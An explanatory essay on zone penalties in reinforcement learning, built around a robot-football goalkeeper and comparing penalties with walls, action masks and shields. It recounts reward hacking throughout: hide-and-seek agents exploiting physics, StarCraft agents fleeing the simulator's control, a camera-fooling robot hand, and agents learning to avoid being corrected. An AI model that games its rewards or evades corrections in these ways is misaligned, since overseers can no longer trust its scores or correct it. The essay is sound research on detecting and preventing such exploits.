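A goalkeeper that rarely leaves its box gets little practice outside it. Suppose an unskilled run upfield raises the chance of a goal by 5 percentage points, a well-practised run would raise it by 20, and the penalty outweighs the benefit of any run that adds less than 10. The goalkeeper tries a few runs, loses reward and stops before it becomes good at them. Its final policy looks sensible given its experience, but a policy that included skilled runs would earn more reward even after the penalty.

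An anecdote about a walking robot illustrates a stricter version of this. Researchers usually end a simulated humanoid's episode when its torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the limit, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the ground would lose reward for wasted energy, making its earlier steps look worse than they were. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected behaviour, describes what happened when Batra and colleagues removed the limit.

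Batra and colleagues used a method from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which collects many ways of moving instead of finding a single best one. It sorts them by the share of time each foot touches the ground. In one fast jumping gait, for example, the left foot is down 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent. The researchers had assumed that both values couldn't be near zero. Without the height limit, the robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

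The height limit ended the episode, so the robot could never practise this movement. With a zone penalty, an agent can still learn such behaviour if it gains enough from it. The anecdote comes from a method that deliberately searches for varied behaviour, so ordinary training might not have found the movement even without the limit. Dharna and colleagues give no speed for it, so there is no evidence that the limit kept the robot from a faster way to travel.

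The loss doesn't matter if the designer would have rejected the behaviour anyway, as when a robot that is meant to walk slides on its hips instead. But it does matter when the zone is only a guess about how to play well. A team losing in the last minute may do best to send its goalkeeper forward, because conceding again would hardly change the result, and a designer thinking of ordinary play might not have considered that when drawing the box. Introducing the penalty late would help here too, since the goalkeeper could become good at running upfield before it was penalised for doing so. The designer could also train one team without the penalty, watch what its goalkeeper does outside the box, and then decide whether to forbid it.

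### Players who cannot cover for each other

If a defender loses the ball upfield, a teammate confined to another zone may be the only player close enough to stop the attack. In *Positioning to Win*, MacAlpine, Barrera and Stone (2012) measured how much rigid positions hurt a team's performance in a simulated robot football league. They programmed the positions by hand, so the results show the effect of rigid positions, not of learning from a penalty.

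Their standard team has nine robots. Most positions move with the ball at set distances from it, while two defenders stay on a line between the ball and their own goal. The robots swap roles as play develops. The researchers compared this team with variants of itself and with two other strong teams, Apollo3D and CIT3D, in 100 ten-minute games per pairing. The table shows the average goal difference.

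| Team | Against the standard team | Against Apollo3D | Against CIT3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | +1.05 | +3.10 |
| Each robot keeps one role | −0.19 | +0.81 | +2.87 |
| Home positions in fixed boxes | −1.38 | −0.82 | +1.52 |
| All but the goalkeeper go to the ball | +0.09 | +1.69 | +3.56 |

Fixing the positions did far more harm than fixing the roles. The robots in the second row couldn't swap roles, but their positions still moved with the ball. Those in the third row could swap roles, but only among nearly fixed positions.

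Fixed boxes also spread the players out, which explains part of the gap. Few teams in this league could pass well, so most relied on dribbling, and having many players near the ball was an advantage. The team that sent everyone but the goalkeeper to the ball did at least as well as the standard team. MacAlpine and colleagues expect that spreading out might become useful for a team that can pass. A penalty is also less rigid than a programmed position.

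An opponent could do more damage by learning where a confined player won't go. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, for example, a goalkeeper almost never gains from a ten-step dash outside its box, so an opponent could safely keep the ball that far from the box while waiting for support. Self-play gives opponents plenty of time to discover this. This is still reasoning rather than an observed result, because MacAlpine and colleagues' opponents did not adapt to the fixed boxes.

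Making the zone move with the ball reduces both problems. The goalkeeper's zone could slide along the line between the ball and the goal, and a defender's could stay a set distance behind the ball. The players already observe the ball, so they can learn where their zones are without an extra input. However, a long kick can move a zone many metres in a second and leave a player outside it through no fault of its own. A graded edge would help the player learn which way to run. If the whole team receives the penalty, it might still discourage useful long passes, so the designer may need to suspend it while players catch up.

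Robots can also swap zones. When the goalkeeper in the standard team is the closest player to the ball, it goes for the ball and a teammate stands in front of the goal. The robots have to agree on who covers, which is difficult because each sees only part of the pitch. MacAlpine and colleagues let them vote by radio, and in a five-minute test all nine agreed on the roles 100 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without voting. A team that couldn't communicate lost to the standard team by 0.30 goals per game, a wider margin than the team whose robots never swapped roles.

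## Does the unwanted behaviour stop, or does it move elsewhere?

Displacement occurs when a new unwanted strategy appears after a designer has penalised or blocked an earlier one. For example, a zone penalty might stop a goalkeeper from running upfield, but the goalkeeper might then start shooting at the far goal from the edge of its box whenever it gets the ball. The best-known possible example comes from the hide-and-seek game, where the researchers penalised agents for leaving the playing area and the agents later learned several tricks that nobody had planned.

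### Hide-and-seek in order

In the first versions of the game, the floor went on forever. The seekers can't move during a preparation phase at the start. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to use this time to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it, away from the seekers, without ever stopping. The wall blocked the seekers' view, and hiders earn reward for staying out of sight. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders "would always win" this way. They don't say in how many training runs the hiders learned the trick, so it may have been uncommon.

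The endless running stopped after Baker and colleagues put walls around the playing area and penalised agents for going outside it. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls, but Baker and colleagues trained agents in several versions of the game, and not all of them had walls. Dharna and colleagues also describe a penalty that depends on how far outside an agent goes, whereas the original paper gives a flat -10.

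A penalty of 10 is large for this game, because the hiders' ordinary reward is either 1 or -1 and running away can improve it by at most 2 per step. If the penalty applies at every step outside, running away is never worthwhile. If it applied only once per trip, five steps of being hidden instead of seen would offset it, and any more would make running away worthwhile.

With endless running ruled out, the agents began to use the objects inside the arena. Hiders wedged blocks into the entrances of their rooms and locked them. Seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Later, both teams found weaknesses in the physics simulator. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, which forced it through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked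 because the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when they aren't on the ground. OpenAI counts up to six strategies and counterstrategies in the game, some of which its researchers hadn't known the environment supported.

### Did the penalty lead to the later tricks?

The ramp trick and the box riding might also have appeared without the penalty, even though describing them in this order makes it seem that the agents escaped from one restriction after another.

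Box riding has the weakest connection to the penalty. The seekers learned to ride boxes, but it was the hiders who had run endlessly. The seekers did it because the hiders were in shelters and the ramps were locked, and neither obstacle involved the edge of the arena.

The ramp trick looks more like displacement, because the penalty depends on an agent's own position and hiders can push a ramp out of the arena without being penalised. But the penalty isn't their reason for doing it. Removing ramps helps hiders because seekers use ramps to get into shelters, and that would be equally true without the boundary penalty, as long as hiders still relied on shelters.

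The hiders might not have relied on shelters, though. Hiders that can win by running away forever have little reason to build anything or worry about ramps. Stopping the running made the later strategies worth learning, so the new boundary contributed to the ramp trick in a weak sense. It contributed in the same way to the shelters, which the researchers were pleased with. Nothing in the accounts supports the stronger claim that hiders pushed ramps out of the arena because they could no longer leave it themselves.

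Baker and colleagues came close to testing this question by training agents with the boundary penalty off, partly on and fully on. The same trapping strategy appeared at all three settings, so the penalty didn't cause it, but larger penalties delayed it. The full penalty also changed how the hiders played, as they stayed in the centre and pushed the seekers with a box. The comparison doesn't cover ramp removal or box riding, so the origin of those tricks remains open.

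It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed to the original success. The walls limited the hiders too, and either might have been enough to stop the running. In some versions without walls, Baker and colleagues saw agents running with boxes as shields, but they don't say whether the penalty applied there. If it did, the hiders had kept most of the old strategy and used it in a smaller space.

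A designer could run the same kind of comparison for a goalkeeper. Suppose that with a zone penalty, it learns to shoot from the edge of its box in six of ten training runs. If it also does so in six of ten runs without the penalty, the penalty hasn't displaced anything. If it never does so without the penalty, the penalty is probably responsible.

Baker and colleagues also describe a variant that penalises agents for taking objects outside, so the penalty covers the ramp trick too. The hiders can still stop the seekers from using a ramp by locking it in place inside the arena, but this is the kind of play the researchers hoped for, and OpenAI counts ramp defence as the fourth stage of the game. So even when a penalty pushes agents towards a similar strategy, the new one may be acceptable.

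### Exploits at other boundaries

In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents gained by crossing the boundary itself. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose in the first experiments and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's field of control, where the simulator handed the units back to the game's built-in program, which fought competently. The researchers ended this by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in program couldn't take over.

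The designers could have penalised the agents for leaving instead, but the right size of penalty would have changed during training. Suppose a win is worth 1, the agents win 20 per cent of battles when they fight for themselves, and the built-in program wins 80 per cent when they leave the fighting to it. A one-time penalty for leaving has to exceed 0.6. Once the agents can win half their battles, it only has to exceed 0.3. If the penalty starts just above 0.3, the agents may never become good enough for it to work, because agents that always leave the field get no practice at fighting.

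The same project produced another exploit, and it is uncertain which came first. The researchers had rewarded agents for reducing an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units regain their shields over time, so the agents repeatedly let them recover and damaged them again to collect more reward. In one passage, Dharna and colleagues say that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, which would suggest that the patch moved the unwanted behaviour elsewhere. But Foerster says the agents ran out of the field in the first experiments, which had no extra reward for partial progress. Without a reward for damage, the shield exploit earns nothing, so if his account is right, the agents weren't reacting to the patch when they left the field.

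Agents can also earn reward by crossing a boundary back and forth. Suppose a navigation agent gets 1 point each time it enters a set radius around its goal, and the episode continues afterwards. It earns 1 point if it arrives and stays, but it can earn 50 points in 100 steps by repeatedly stepping out and back in. A goalkeeper agent that gets a bonus for returning to its box has the same incentive, unless it loses at least as much each time it leaves.

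An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to exploit a repeatable reward. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the track had had no lagoon or the targets had been in slightly different places. Similarly, a bonus for entering a zone can be harmless on one pitch and easy to exploit on another.

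In football, an agent might use the edge of the pitch against its opponents. An attacker facing only a goalkeeper could shoot, but the goalkeeper may save the ball. If the attacker instead kicks the ball out of play and the goalkeeper has to throw it back in, the goal is empty when play restarts. In an often-repeated anecdote, an agent learns this trick in the simulator that *Google Research Football* (2019) introduced. We can't tell from an anecdote how often training leads to such behaviour, but the incentive is clear enough. A penalty for players who leave the pitch wouldn't discourage this, because only the ball leaves.

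### The nearest unblocked strategy

There is also a general argument for expecting the behaviour to move elsewhere. Suppose an optimiser, meaning any system that searches for whatever scores best, settles on an action $X$ that the designer doesn't want, and the designer adds a penalty $P$ meant to cover $X$. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the next-best action may then be one very similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger $P$.

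The argument works because the penalty doesn't remove whatever made $X$ attractive. If a goalkeeper runs upfield because it earns reward for moving the ball forward, a penalty for leaving its box reduces the net reward for running. Long kicks from the edge of the box still earn the full reward for moving the ball forward.

Whether a penalised agent switches to another unwanted behaviour depends on which remaining strategy earns the most reward. Suppose hiders earn an average reward of 0.9 per step by running away, 0.7 by pushing ramps through the wall, and 0.6 by sheltering behind locked boxes as intended. If the designer penalises only running away, the ramp trick becomes the best strategy. If the designer penalises both, the intended play does. The designer therefore needs to penalise every exploit that earns more than the intended play. A single penalty would be enough if running away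 were the only such exploit.

Agents can find more exploits as they become more capable. *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines an AI told to produce human happiness. When it settles on something bad, such as giving people heroin, its designers penalise that. The AI behaves acceptably until it gains new options, and then it finds another drug or trick that the penalty doesn't cover. Similarly, a goalkeeper that can't kick far gains nothing by shooting from inside its box, so a zone penalty might appear to work until the goalkeeper learns to kick farther.

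The argument that unwanted behaviour moves elsewhere has three preconditions. First, the system must choose actions for their results, so that a different action with the same result is equally attractive. Reinforcement learning agents roughly meet this condition, because training favours whatever increases the return, although an agent may never try the alternative. Second, the setting must be too complicated for the designer to list every similar action. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is a near-copy of it. Third, the system must lack a complete definition of what the designer values. A chess program has such a definition, because the rules define which final positions are wins, so its designers don't have to forbid bad moves one by one.

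If the designer cares only about position, they can check that the rule covers every case, because each point on the pitch is either inside the zone or outside it. This is roughly the situation at an arena boundary. A penalty larger than any possible gain from leaving can then solve the problem completely, as it could with endless running.

A role zone is harder because position is a proxy for the behaviour the designer wants. A goalkeeper can stay in its box and still fail to guard the goal. It might stand in the wrong corner or keep giving the ball away with long shots, and nobody can list every such failure.

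*Nearest unblocked strategy* recommends that designers list what a system may do instead of what it may not. A zone penalty does this for position, because it penalises the agent for being anywhere outside the permitted region, but it doesn't limit what the agent does inside that region. Designers could extend the list to actions, for example by rewarding only certain kinds of pass, but a short list would also exclude many good actions for a goalkeeper.

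The argument doesn't give a probability, and its evidence is mostly an analogy with people. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that barely complies. The hide-and-seek agents fit this pattern poorly. They did find further exploits, but these didn't closely resemble the one the researchers had blocked. Pushing a ramp through a wall has little in common with running away behind a shield, except that in both cases something ends up outside the arena.

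### A theorem about imperfect rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approach the problem mathematically. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. The two are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

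where $J$ is the expected return. Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ would then look like progress during training while making the agent worse at what the designer wants. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their introductory example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1 point each. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable. The robot may ignore the kitchen, but it never gains proxy reward by doing a worse job. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

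Small differences in value can matter too. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room, while the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any one, so the proxy is right to rank cleaning more rooms higher. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which total 2.5, but the proxy still ranks cleaning the two rooms higher.

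Skalse and colleagues prove that no such safe simplifications exist when the agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each combination of state and action, and an agent can adjust its probabilities to visit some combinations slightly more and others slightly less. Unless one of the two conditions holds, some such adjustment raises one return and lowers the other.

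The table uses invented numbers for a goalkeeper with three policies to show the difference probabilities make. The true return measures what the designer wants, while the training return includes the usual rewards for the ball and a zone penalty.

| Policy | True return | Training return |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box only for loose balls | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Never leave the box | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Roam the whole pitch | 0.20 | 0.10 |

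Both columns put the policies in the same order, so with only these three to choose from, the rewards are unhackable. Now suppose the goalkeeper can pick a policy at random before each match, going for loose balls 85 per cent of the time and roaming 15 per cent of the time. This mixture has a higher true return than never leaving the box, at 0.625, but a lower training return, at 0.4825. Switching from the mixture to staying in the box would therefore increase the goalkeeper's training return and make it slightly less useful.

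The example also shows that hackability is a weak property. Both rewards agree on the best policy, and a goalkeeper that learns to leave only for loose balls does what the designer wanted. By the theorem, a misleading step exists, but training might never take it. Skalse and colleagues also prove that considering only policies with a high proxy return doesn't remove the problem. They acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open whether a hackable proxy could still be safe in an approximate sense or with limited training.

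The proof assumes a single agent, a finite number of states and actions, and an environment with fixed rules. In a football match, players can stand anywhere on the pitch, and their opponents may be learning too. The theorem therefore applies directly only to a simplified match, such as one played on a grid after the other players' policies have stopped changing.

Restricting the agent's options can restore safety. Skalse and colleagues show that any finite set of policies has at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of rewards, though the designer's own pair may not be among them. For example, a designer choosing among ten trained goalkeepers has a finite set of policies, and can play all ten in test matches to check whether those with the highest training returns also guard the goal best. If the two rankings match, the designer can safely use training return to choose among those ten, but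 the rankings may no longer match after another week of training.

There is some experimental evidence for that last risk. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some published cases, the true and proxy rewards rose together for a while, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. So even if a designer checks a goalkeeper halfway through training and finds it guarding the goal properly, it could stop doing so later in training.

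### Four ways around a zone penalty

Under a zone penalty, an agent can still leave its zone and accept the penalty, act across the boundary from inside its zone, move objects or other players, or exploit how the designer measures position. These behaviours need different responses, and a larger penalty directly discourages only the first.

An agent has reason to leave its zone when it gains more reward outside than the penalty takes away. In simple tag, the prey has reason to step over the edge when doing so avoids a collision. The designer can easily detect these trips, because the penalties appear in the agent's reward, and can stop them by raising the penalty above the gain.

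An agent can also affect what happens outside its zone without leaving it. A goalkeeper can shoot from the edge of its box, and a robot arm can reach over the line while its base stays inside. Raising the penalty for leaving does nothing to discourage this, and may encourage it by making leaving less rewarding. Some of these actions are useful. A long clearance to a free teammate is good goalkeeping, but a shot from 90 metres usually gives the ball away. To discourage only the bad kicks, the designer has to reward or penalise the result of the kick, for example by subtracting reward when the other team gets the ball. That adds another imperfect reward, which might lead the goalkeeper to hold on to the ball for too long.

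The ramp trick involved moving an object that the penalty didn't cover, and the attacker in the football anecdote moved the ball to draw the goalkeeper away. Agents may also move their opponents, as the hiders did when they pushed seekers with a box. Under TiZero's rewards, one team's penalty for going out of bounds is the other team's gain, so if the simulator lets players shove each other, a team could gain a little reward by pushing opponents over the touchline. With role zones, opponents could also push a goalkeeper out of its box, and it would be penalised for leaving involuntarily. The designer can extend the penalty to objects or exempt players who were pushed, but each change needs a new definition of who moved what.

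An agent can exploit the way its position is measured without changing what it does with the ball or its opponents. In one real case, people trained a robot hand by watching video clips and judging whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

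A simulator has each player's exact position, but the designer still has to define what counts as being outside. If the rule uses the centre of the body, a simulated humanoid can stretch a leg over the line without being penalised. The rule may also leave out certain times. OpenAI says all agents in hide-and-seek receive zero reward during the preparation phase. If this includes the boundary penalty, a hider could leave the arena during that phase without being penalised, as long as it returned before the phase ended. Physical robots have the additional problem that they estimate their positions from sensors, so a robot can avoid a penalty based on the estimate by appearing to be in its zone, even when it is outside.

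### Noticing that the behaviour has moved

Rising reward doesn't show that a penalty has worked. The StarCraft researchers saw rewards rise while their agents were running off the battlefield, which they discovered by watching the agents. OpenAI warns that reward is an especially poor guide when several agents compete, because it may look the same whether both sides are improving or both have stopped improving.

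OpenAI also considered tracking how far agents moved objects, but total distance can mislead because it doesn't show direction. A ramp that the hiders drag to the middle of a room and one that they force through the outer wall could produce the same figure. To catch the ramp trick with a statistic, a designer would have to suspect that ramps might leave the arena and record where each one ends up. Watching a sample of matches can reveal exploits the designer didn't anticipate, although the sample may miss a rare one.

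For a goalkeeper, the designer could record how often it crosses the edge of its box, where it sends the ball, and how often opponents have a clear path to goal while the goalkeeper is inside. Total time outside the box isn't enough, because a goalkeeper that steps out for one step 50 times in a match spends as long outside as one that makes a single 50-step run. The long run might be an attempt to reach a loose ball, while the 50 short exits suggest that the goalkeeper has found some advantage at the edge of the box.

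## Do walls, blocked actions and fixed positions work better?

A zone penalty reduces the agent's reward for leaving its zone but doesn't stop it from leaving. A designer can instead build a wall, remove the actions that lead across the zone boundary, correct those actions after the agent picks them, or use a hand-written program to set each player's position. When these methods work, they prevent exits more reliably than a penalty does. But most need more knowledge in advance, and they can block useful exits along with harmful ones.

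### Walls

A wall needs only a boundary and a simulator that handles collisions correctly. Agents then can't cross it, however large the reward for crossing. But they can exploit flaws in the physics, as hide-and-seek agents did when they forced ramps through the outer wall. The StarCraft researchers also solved their problem by changing how the boundary worked instead of changing the reward.

A wall around a role zone has to stop the goalkeeper while letting the ball and all the other players through. A simulator can do this by checking only the goalkeeper for collisions with the wall, but nobody can build such a wall on a real pitch. The wall would also keep the goalkeeper from reaching any loose ball outside its box.

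### Removing the action

Action masking prevents an agent from choosing certain actions. The policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of every forbidden action with a large negative number before the conversion, so its probability is practically zero. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four equally likely actions, where forbidding one raises the probability of each of the others from 25 to 33 per cent. They also prove that a common family of training methods still works with a mask.

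The designer has to know where each action leads. This is easy on a grid, where a move to the right always ends one square to the right, but elsewhere it can take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives the example of civil engineering, where checking whether one design change is allowed may take extensive simulation.

A correct action mask stops the agent from choosing to leave its zone, but an opponent can still push it out. If the mask forbids every action that ends outside the zone, a goalkeeper pushed several metres out may have no permitted action left, so the designer needs a separate rule for getting it back.

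A mask and a penalty can lead to different policies, even in a small grid. Five squares lie in a row, and the goalkeeper's box covers squares 1 to 3. The goalkeeper is on square 3, and a loose ball is on square 5. If the goalkeeper goes for the ball, it spends two steps outside the box and the episode then ends. It earns 1 if it reaches the ball before an attacker and 0 otherwise. Staying in the box earns 0. If the chance of winning the ball is $p$ and the penalty is $c$ per step outside, going for the ball earns $p - 2c$ on average.

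| Chance of winning the ball | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.6 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Stay (going earns −0.1) | Stay (going earns −0.9) | Stay |
| 90% | Go (going earns 0.5) | Stay (going earns −0.3) | Stay |

With the smaller penalty, the goalkeeper leaves only when its chance of winning the ball is above 40 per cent. With the mask it never leaves, even for a ball it is certain to win. Any penalty above 0.5 gives the same result as the mask here. *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, describes how, in general, the best policy stops choosing a forbidden action as the penalty for it grows without limit, just as it would under a mask.

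A mask and a very large penalty can still produce different behaviour during training. A penalised agent may stay back from the edge of its zone because a random move could take it across. A mask blocks those moves, so the agent has no such reason to stay back.

### Correcting the action

A shield checks each action the agent picks and changes it only if it would break a rule. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to make the change. Replacement substitutes a safe action, either chosen at random or supplied by a fallback controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. If a goalkeeper tries to run diagonally out of its box, replacement might make it stop, while projection might make it run along the edge.

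The shield has to look ahead, because a running player can't stop instantly. A goalkeeper running at 5 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second every second needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the shield checks only the next tenth of a second, in which the goalkeeper covers half a metre, it will intervene too late.

A shield can therefore guarantee safety only if its model of the motion covers every relevant possibility, including disturbances and measurement errors. Krasowski and colleagues show that, with such a model, an agent starting in a verified state always has a safe action available until the episode ends. The shield may block some safe actions, but it never allows an unsafe one.

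This requirement is hard to meet in football, where opponents can shove the goalkeeper. A shield that allowed for the hardest possible shove might keep the goalkeeper metres from the edge of its box. Designers often avoid this problem by not counting violations that other agents cause. The check is also harder with several learning players, because whether one player's action is safe may depend on what another does. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) describes earlier work that divides the job among several shields, each monitoring some of the agents.

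Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Performance improved when the agent also lost reward each time the shield intervened. A likely reason is that the agent doesn't experience the consequences of a bad action when a shield prevents it, but can still learn from the penalty that the action was bad.

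Agents can also learn to avoid being corrected. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some learning algorithms ignore corrections completely, while others try to avoid corrections that reduce their reward. Designers who don't want a goalkeeper to look for gaps in its shield should therefore consider this difference when choosing an algorithm.

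### Experiments with masks and early endings

Separate studies compare masks with penalties and early endings with penalties, but none of the experiments described here compares all three on the same task.

Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square and gives an order to the unit there, but usually only two squares contain a unit it can command. They either masked the other squares or subtracted 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from the reward for an invalid choice. They also tested agents trained with the mask after removing it. The table gives average returns, using the best of the four penalty sizes for each map.

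| Map size | Best penalty | Mask | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the largest map, a random choice of square is valid only about once in 300 attempts, so the penalised agents rarely got far enough to earn anything. With the largest penalty, the agent learned to avoid invalid choices but harvested nothing, even on the smallest map.

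A goalkeeper would probably lose much less from having a penalty instead of a mask, because a mask would block only the actions near the edge of the box that take the goalkeeper outside.

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why agents learn badly without a mask. Training that makes an action less likely where it is useless also makes it less likely where it is needed, because the same network chooses actions in both places. In a dungeon game with 43 actions, agents have to descend staircases to make progress. Without a mask, the probability of descending when on a staircase fell from about 2.3 per cent to below 0.01 per cent within 50 million frames. Similarly, a goalkeeper that loses reward for running forward at the front of its box could become less likely to run forward at the back.

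The agents eventually recovered most of the loss, so in this game the mask mainly saved training time. By the end of training, agents with the most successful network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. For two other networks, the mask added 1.6 and 3.5 points.

Removing the mask after training was far more damaging. Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents fell to a score of -0.9, whereas those in the harvesting game kept 43 to 84 per cent of their return. A masked action gets no updates, so the network never learns that it is a bad choice. A goalkeeper trained with a mask in simulation may walk out of its box on a real robot if the mask can't be computed there. Penalties have an advantage here because they train the policy itself to stay inside.

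Zabounidis and colleagues partly solved the problem by training the network to predict which actions the mask would permit. Agents that used these predictions instead of the real mask scored 43.2. The method still needs the correct mask during training.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* argues against putting permissions into the reward. Whether an action is permitted is fixed, while rewards vary by chance, so an agent that receives both as one number has to learn what is permitted from noisy evidence. This is a good argument for masking moves that are always wrong. It is weaker for a goalkeeper's box, because whether the goalkeeper should leave depends on how much it would gain by leaving.

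*CaT* compares early endings with a penalty-based method on a simulated walking robot with more than 60 limits on its movement. When any violation cut off all future reward, the robot learned nothing and earned a return of 0. With graded endings, it earned 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With the penalty-based method, which adds a term for violations to the training objective, it earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is uncertain because these are averages over four training runs and the researchers made their own version of the penalty-based method.

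Ending the episode whenever the robot broke a limit probably failed because an untrained robot always breaks at least one of its many limits. A goalkeeper that has only one limit and starts inside its box wouldn't have this problem, but one that starts upfield would.

In the same project, enforcing a rule where it didn't fit made the robot perform worse. The researchers wanted the robot to keep its body level on flat ground, but it had to tilt to climb a platform. With the style rules always active, the real robot got past 34 per cent of obstacles. The two versions that switched those rules off on rough ground got past 79 and 91 per cent.

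### The air hockey robots

The 2023 Robot Air Hockey Challenge tested how well different approaches kept a robot arm within position limits. The mallet had to stay within the edges of the table and within 2 centimetres of its surface height. The elbow and wrist had to stay above a minimum height, and each joint had limits on its angle and speed (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024, *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*).

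The organisers gave a team 3 penalty points if the mallet left its permitted region during an episode, 2 for breaking a joint's position limit and 1 for breaking a speed limit. They also penalised slow computation. Episodes lasted up to 10 seconds, and each limit counted at most once per episode, so a brief violation counted as much as a long one. A team with more than 500 penalty points in the qualifying stage ranked below every team with fewer, however well it played. The points affected only the ranking, and each team chose its own training rewards.

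The table shows five entries from the qualifying stage, including one of the organisers' baselines. The task score is a weighted success rate, out of 100, for hitting, defending and repositioning the puck.

| Entry | Approach | Task score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Mostly planning and optimisation | 73.8 | 327.5 |
| Air-HocKIT | Learned skills with carefully designed rewards | 66.2 | 341 |
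| RL3_polimi | Learned skills and automatically tuned rules | 41.0 | 920 |
| SpaceR | Learned choice of target positions on the table | 34.4 | 221 |
| ATACOM baseline | Learning restricted to actions within the limits | 27.8 | 33 |

The ATACOM baseline converts any action the agent chooses into a movement within the limits, much as a mask does for a list of separate actions. It had by far the fewest penalty points of the five, but also the lowest task score. SpaceR's agent could only choose targets on the table, but the entry collected 221 penalty points. Restricting the target doesn't ensure that the arm stays within every limit on the way there.

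Liu and colleagues conclude that penalty-based safety is "brittle" in conditions unlike those in training. The evaluation added sensor noise, occasional losses of puck tracking and disturbances to the puck's movement. Small differences in the arm's motion also mattered. Air-HocKIT measured differences of up to 1 centimetre between training and evaluation, half the mallet's permitted deviation in height.

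The tournament results are more favorable to rewards. In the first round, Air-HocKIT averaged about 271 penalty points per game because of a fault in the program that switched between its skills. After the team fixed the fault, the average fell to 12, the lowest of any team in the second round. Air-HocKIT relied on rewards, but the team also measured the arm's properties to make its training simulator more accurate. Its success suggests that rewards can keep an arm within limits if training closely matches real conditions.

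A team could obey the limits and still play badly. The team AJoy averaged 36 points per game, below the 45 allowed for the best safety category, but scored 10 goals in the tournament and conceded 357.

When the organisers moved the top three entries to real robots, they added a filter that checked every action before the arm carried it out. The filter could correct small errors in the mallet's height but not large ones. The mallet also had a spring-loaded rod and a foam core to soften collisions. The organisers combined trained behaviour, the filter and physical protection because none of them was reliable enough alone.

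### Robot footballers with assigned positions

The most successful robot football team described here positions its players with hand-written programs rather than learning. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that won all its three-a-side and five-a-side matches in the Middle Division of the Humanoid Soccer League in 2026. It won the final at RoboCup, the annual robot football championship, 6–0. The robots used reinforcement learning to walk, kick and get up after a fall, while hand-written programs determined where to stand, who should go for the ball and where to pass.

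The program starts with a tactic, which is a list of positions such as left midfielder, each with a location on the pitch. It divides the pitch into Voronoi cells, so every point belongs to the nearest listed location. The team computes these cells in advance for each permitted combination of positions, and if a robot is missing, its neighbours' cells grow to cover the gap. The goalkeeper is always the robot with a particular number. The program assigns the other positions so that the longest walk by any robot is as short as possible.

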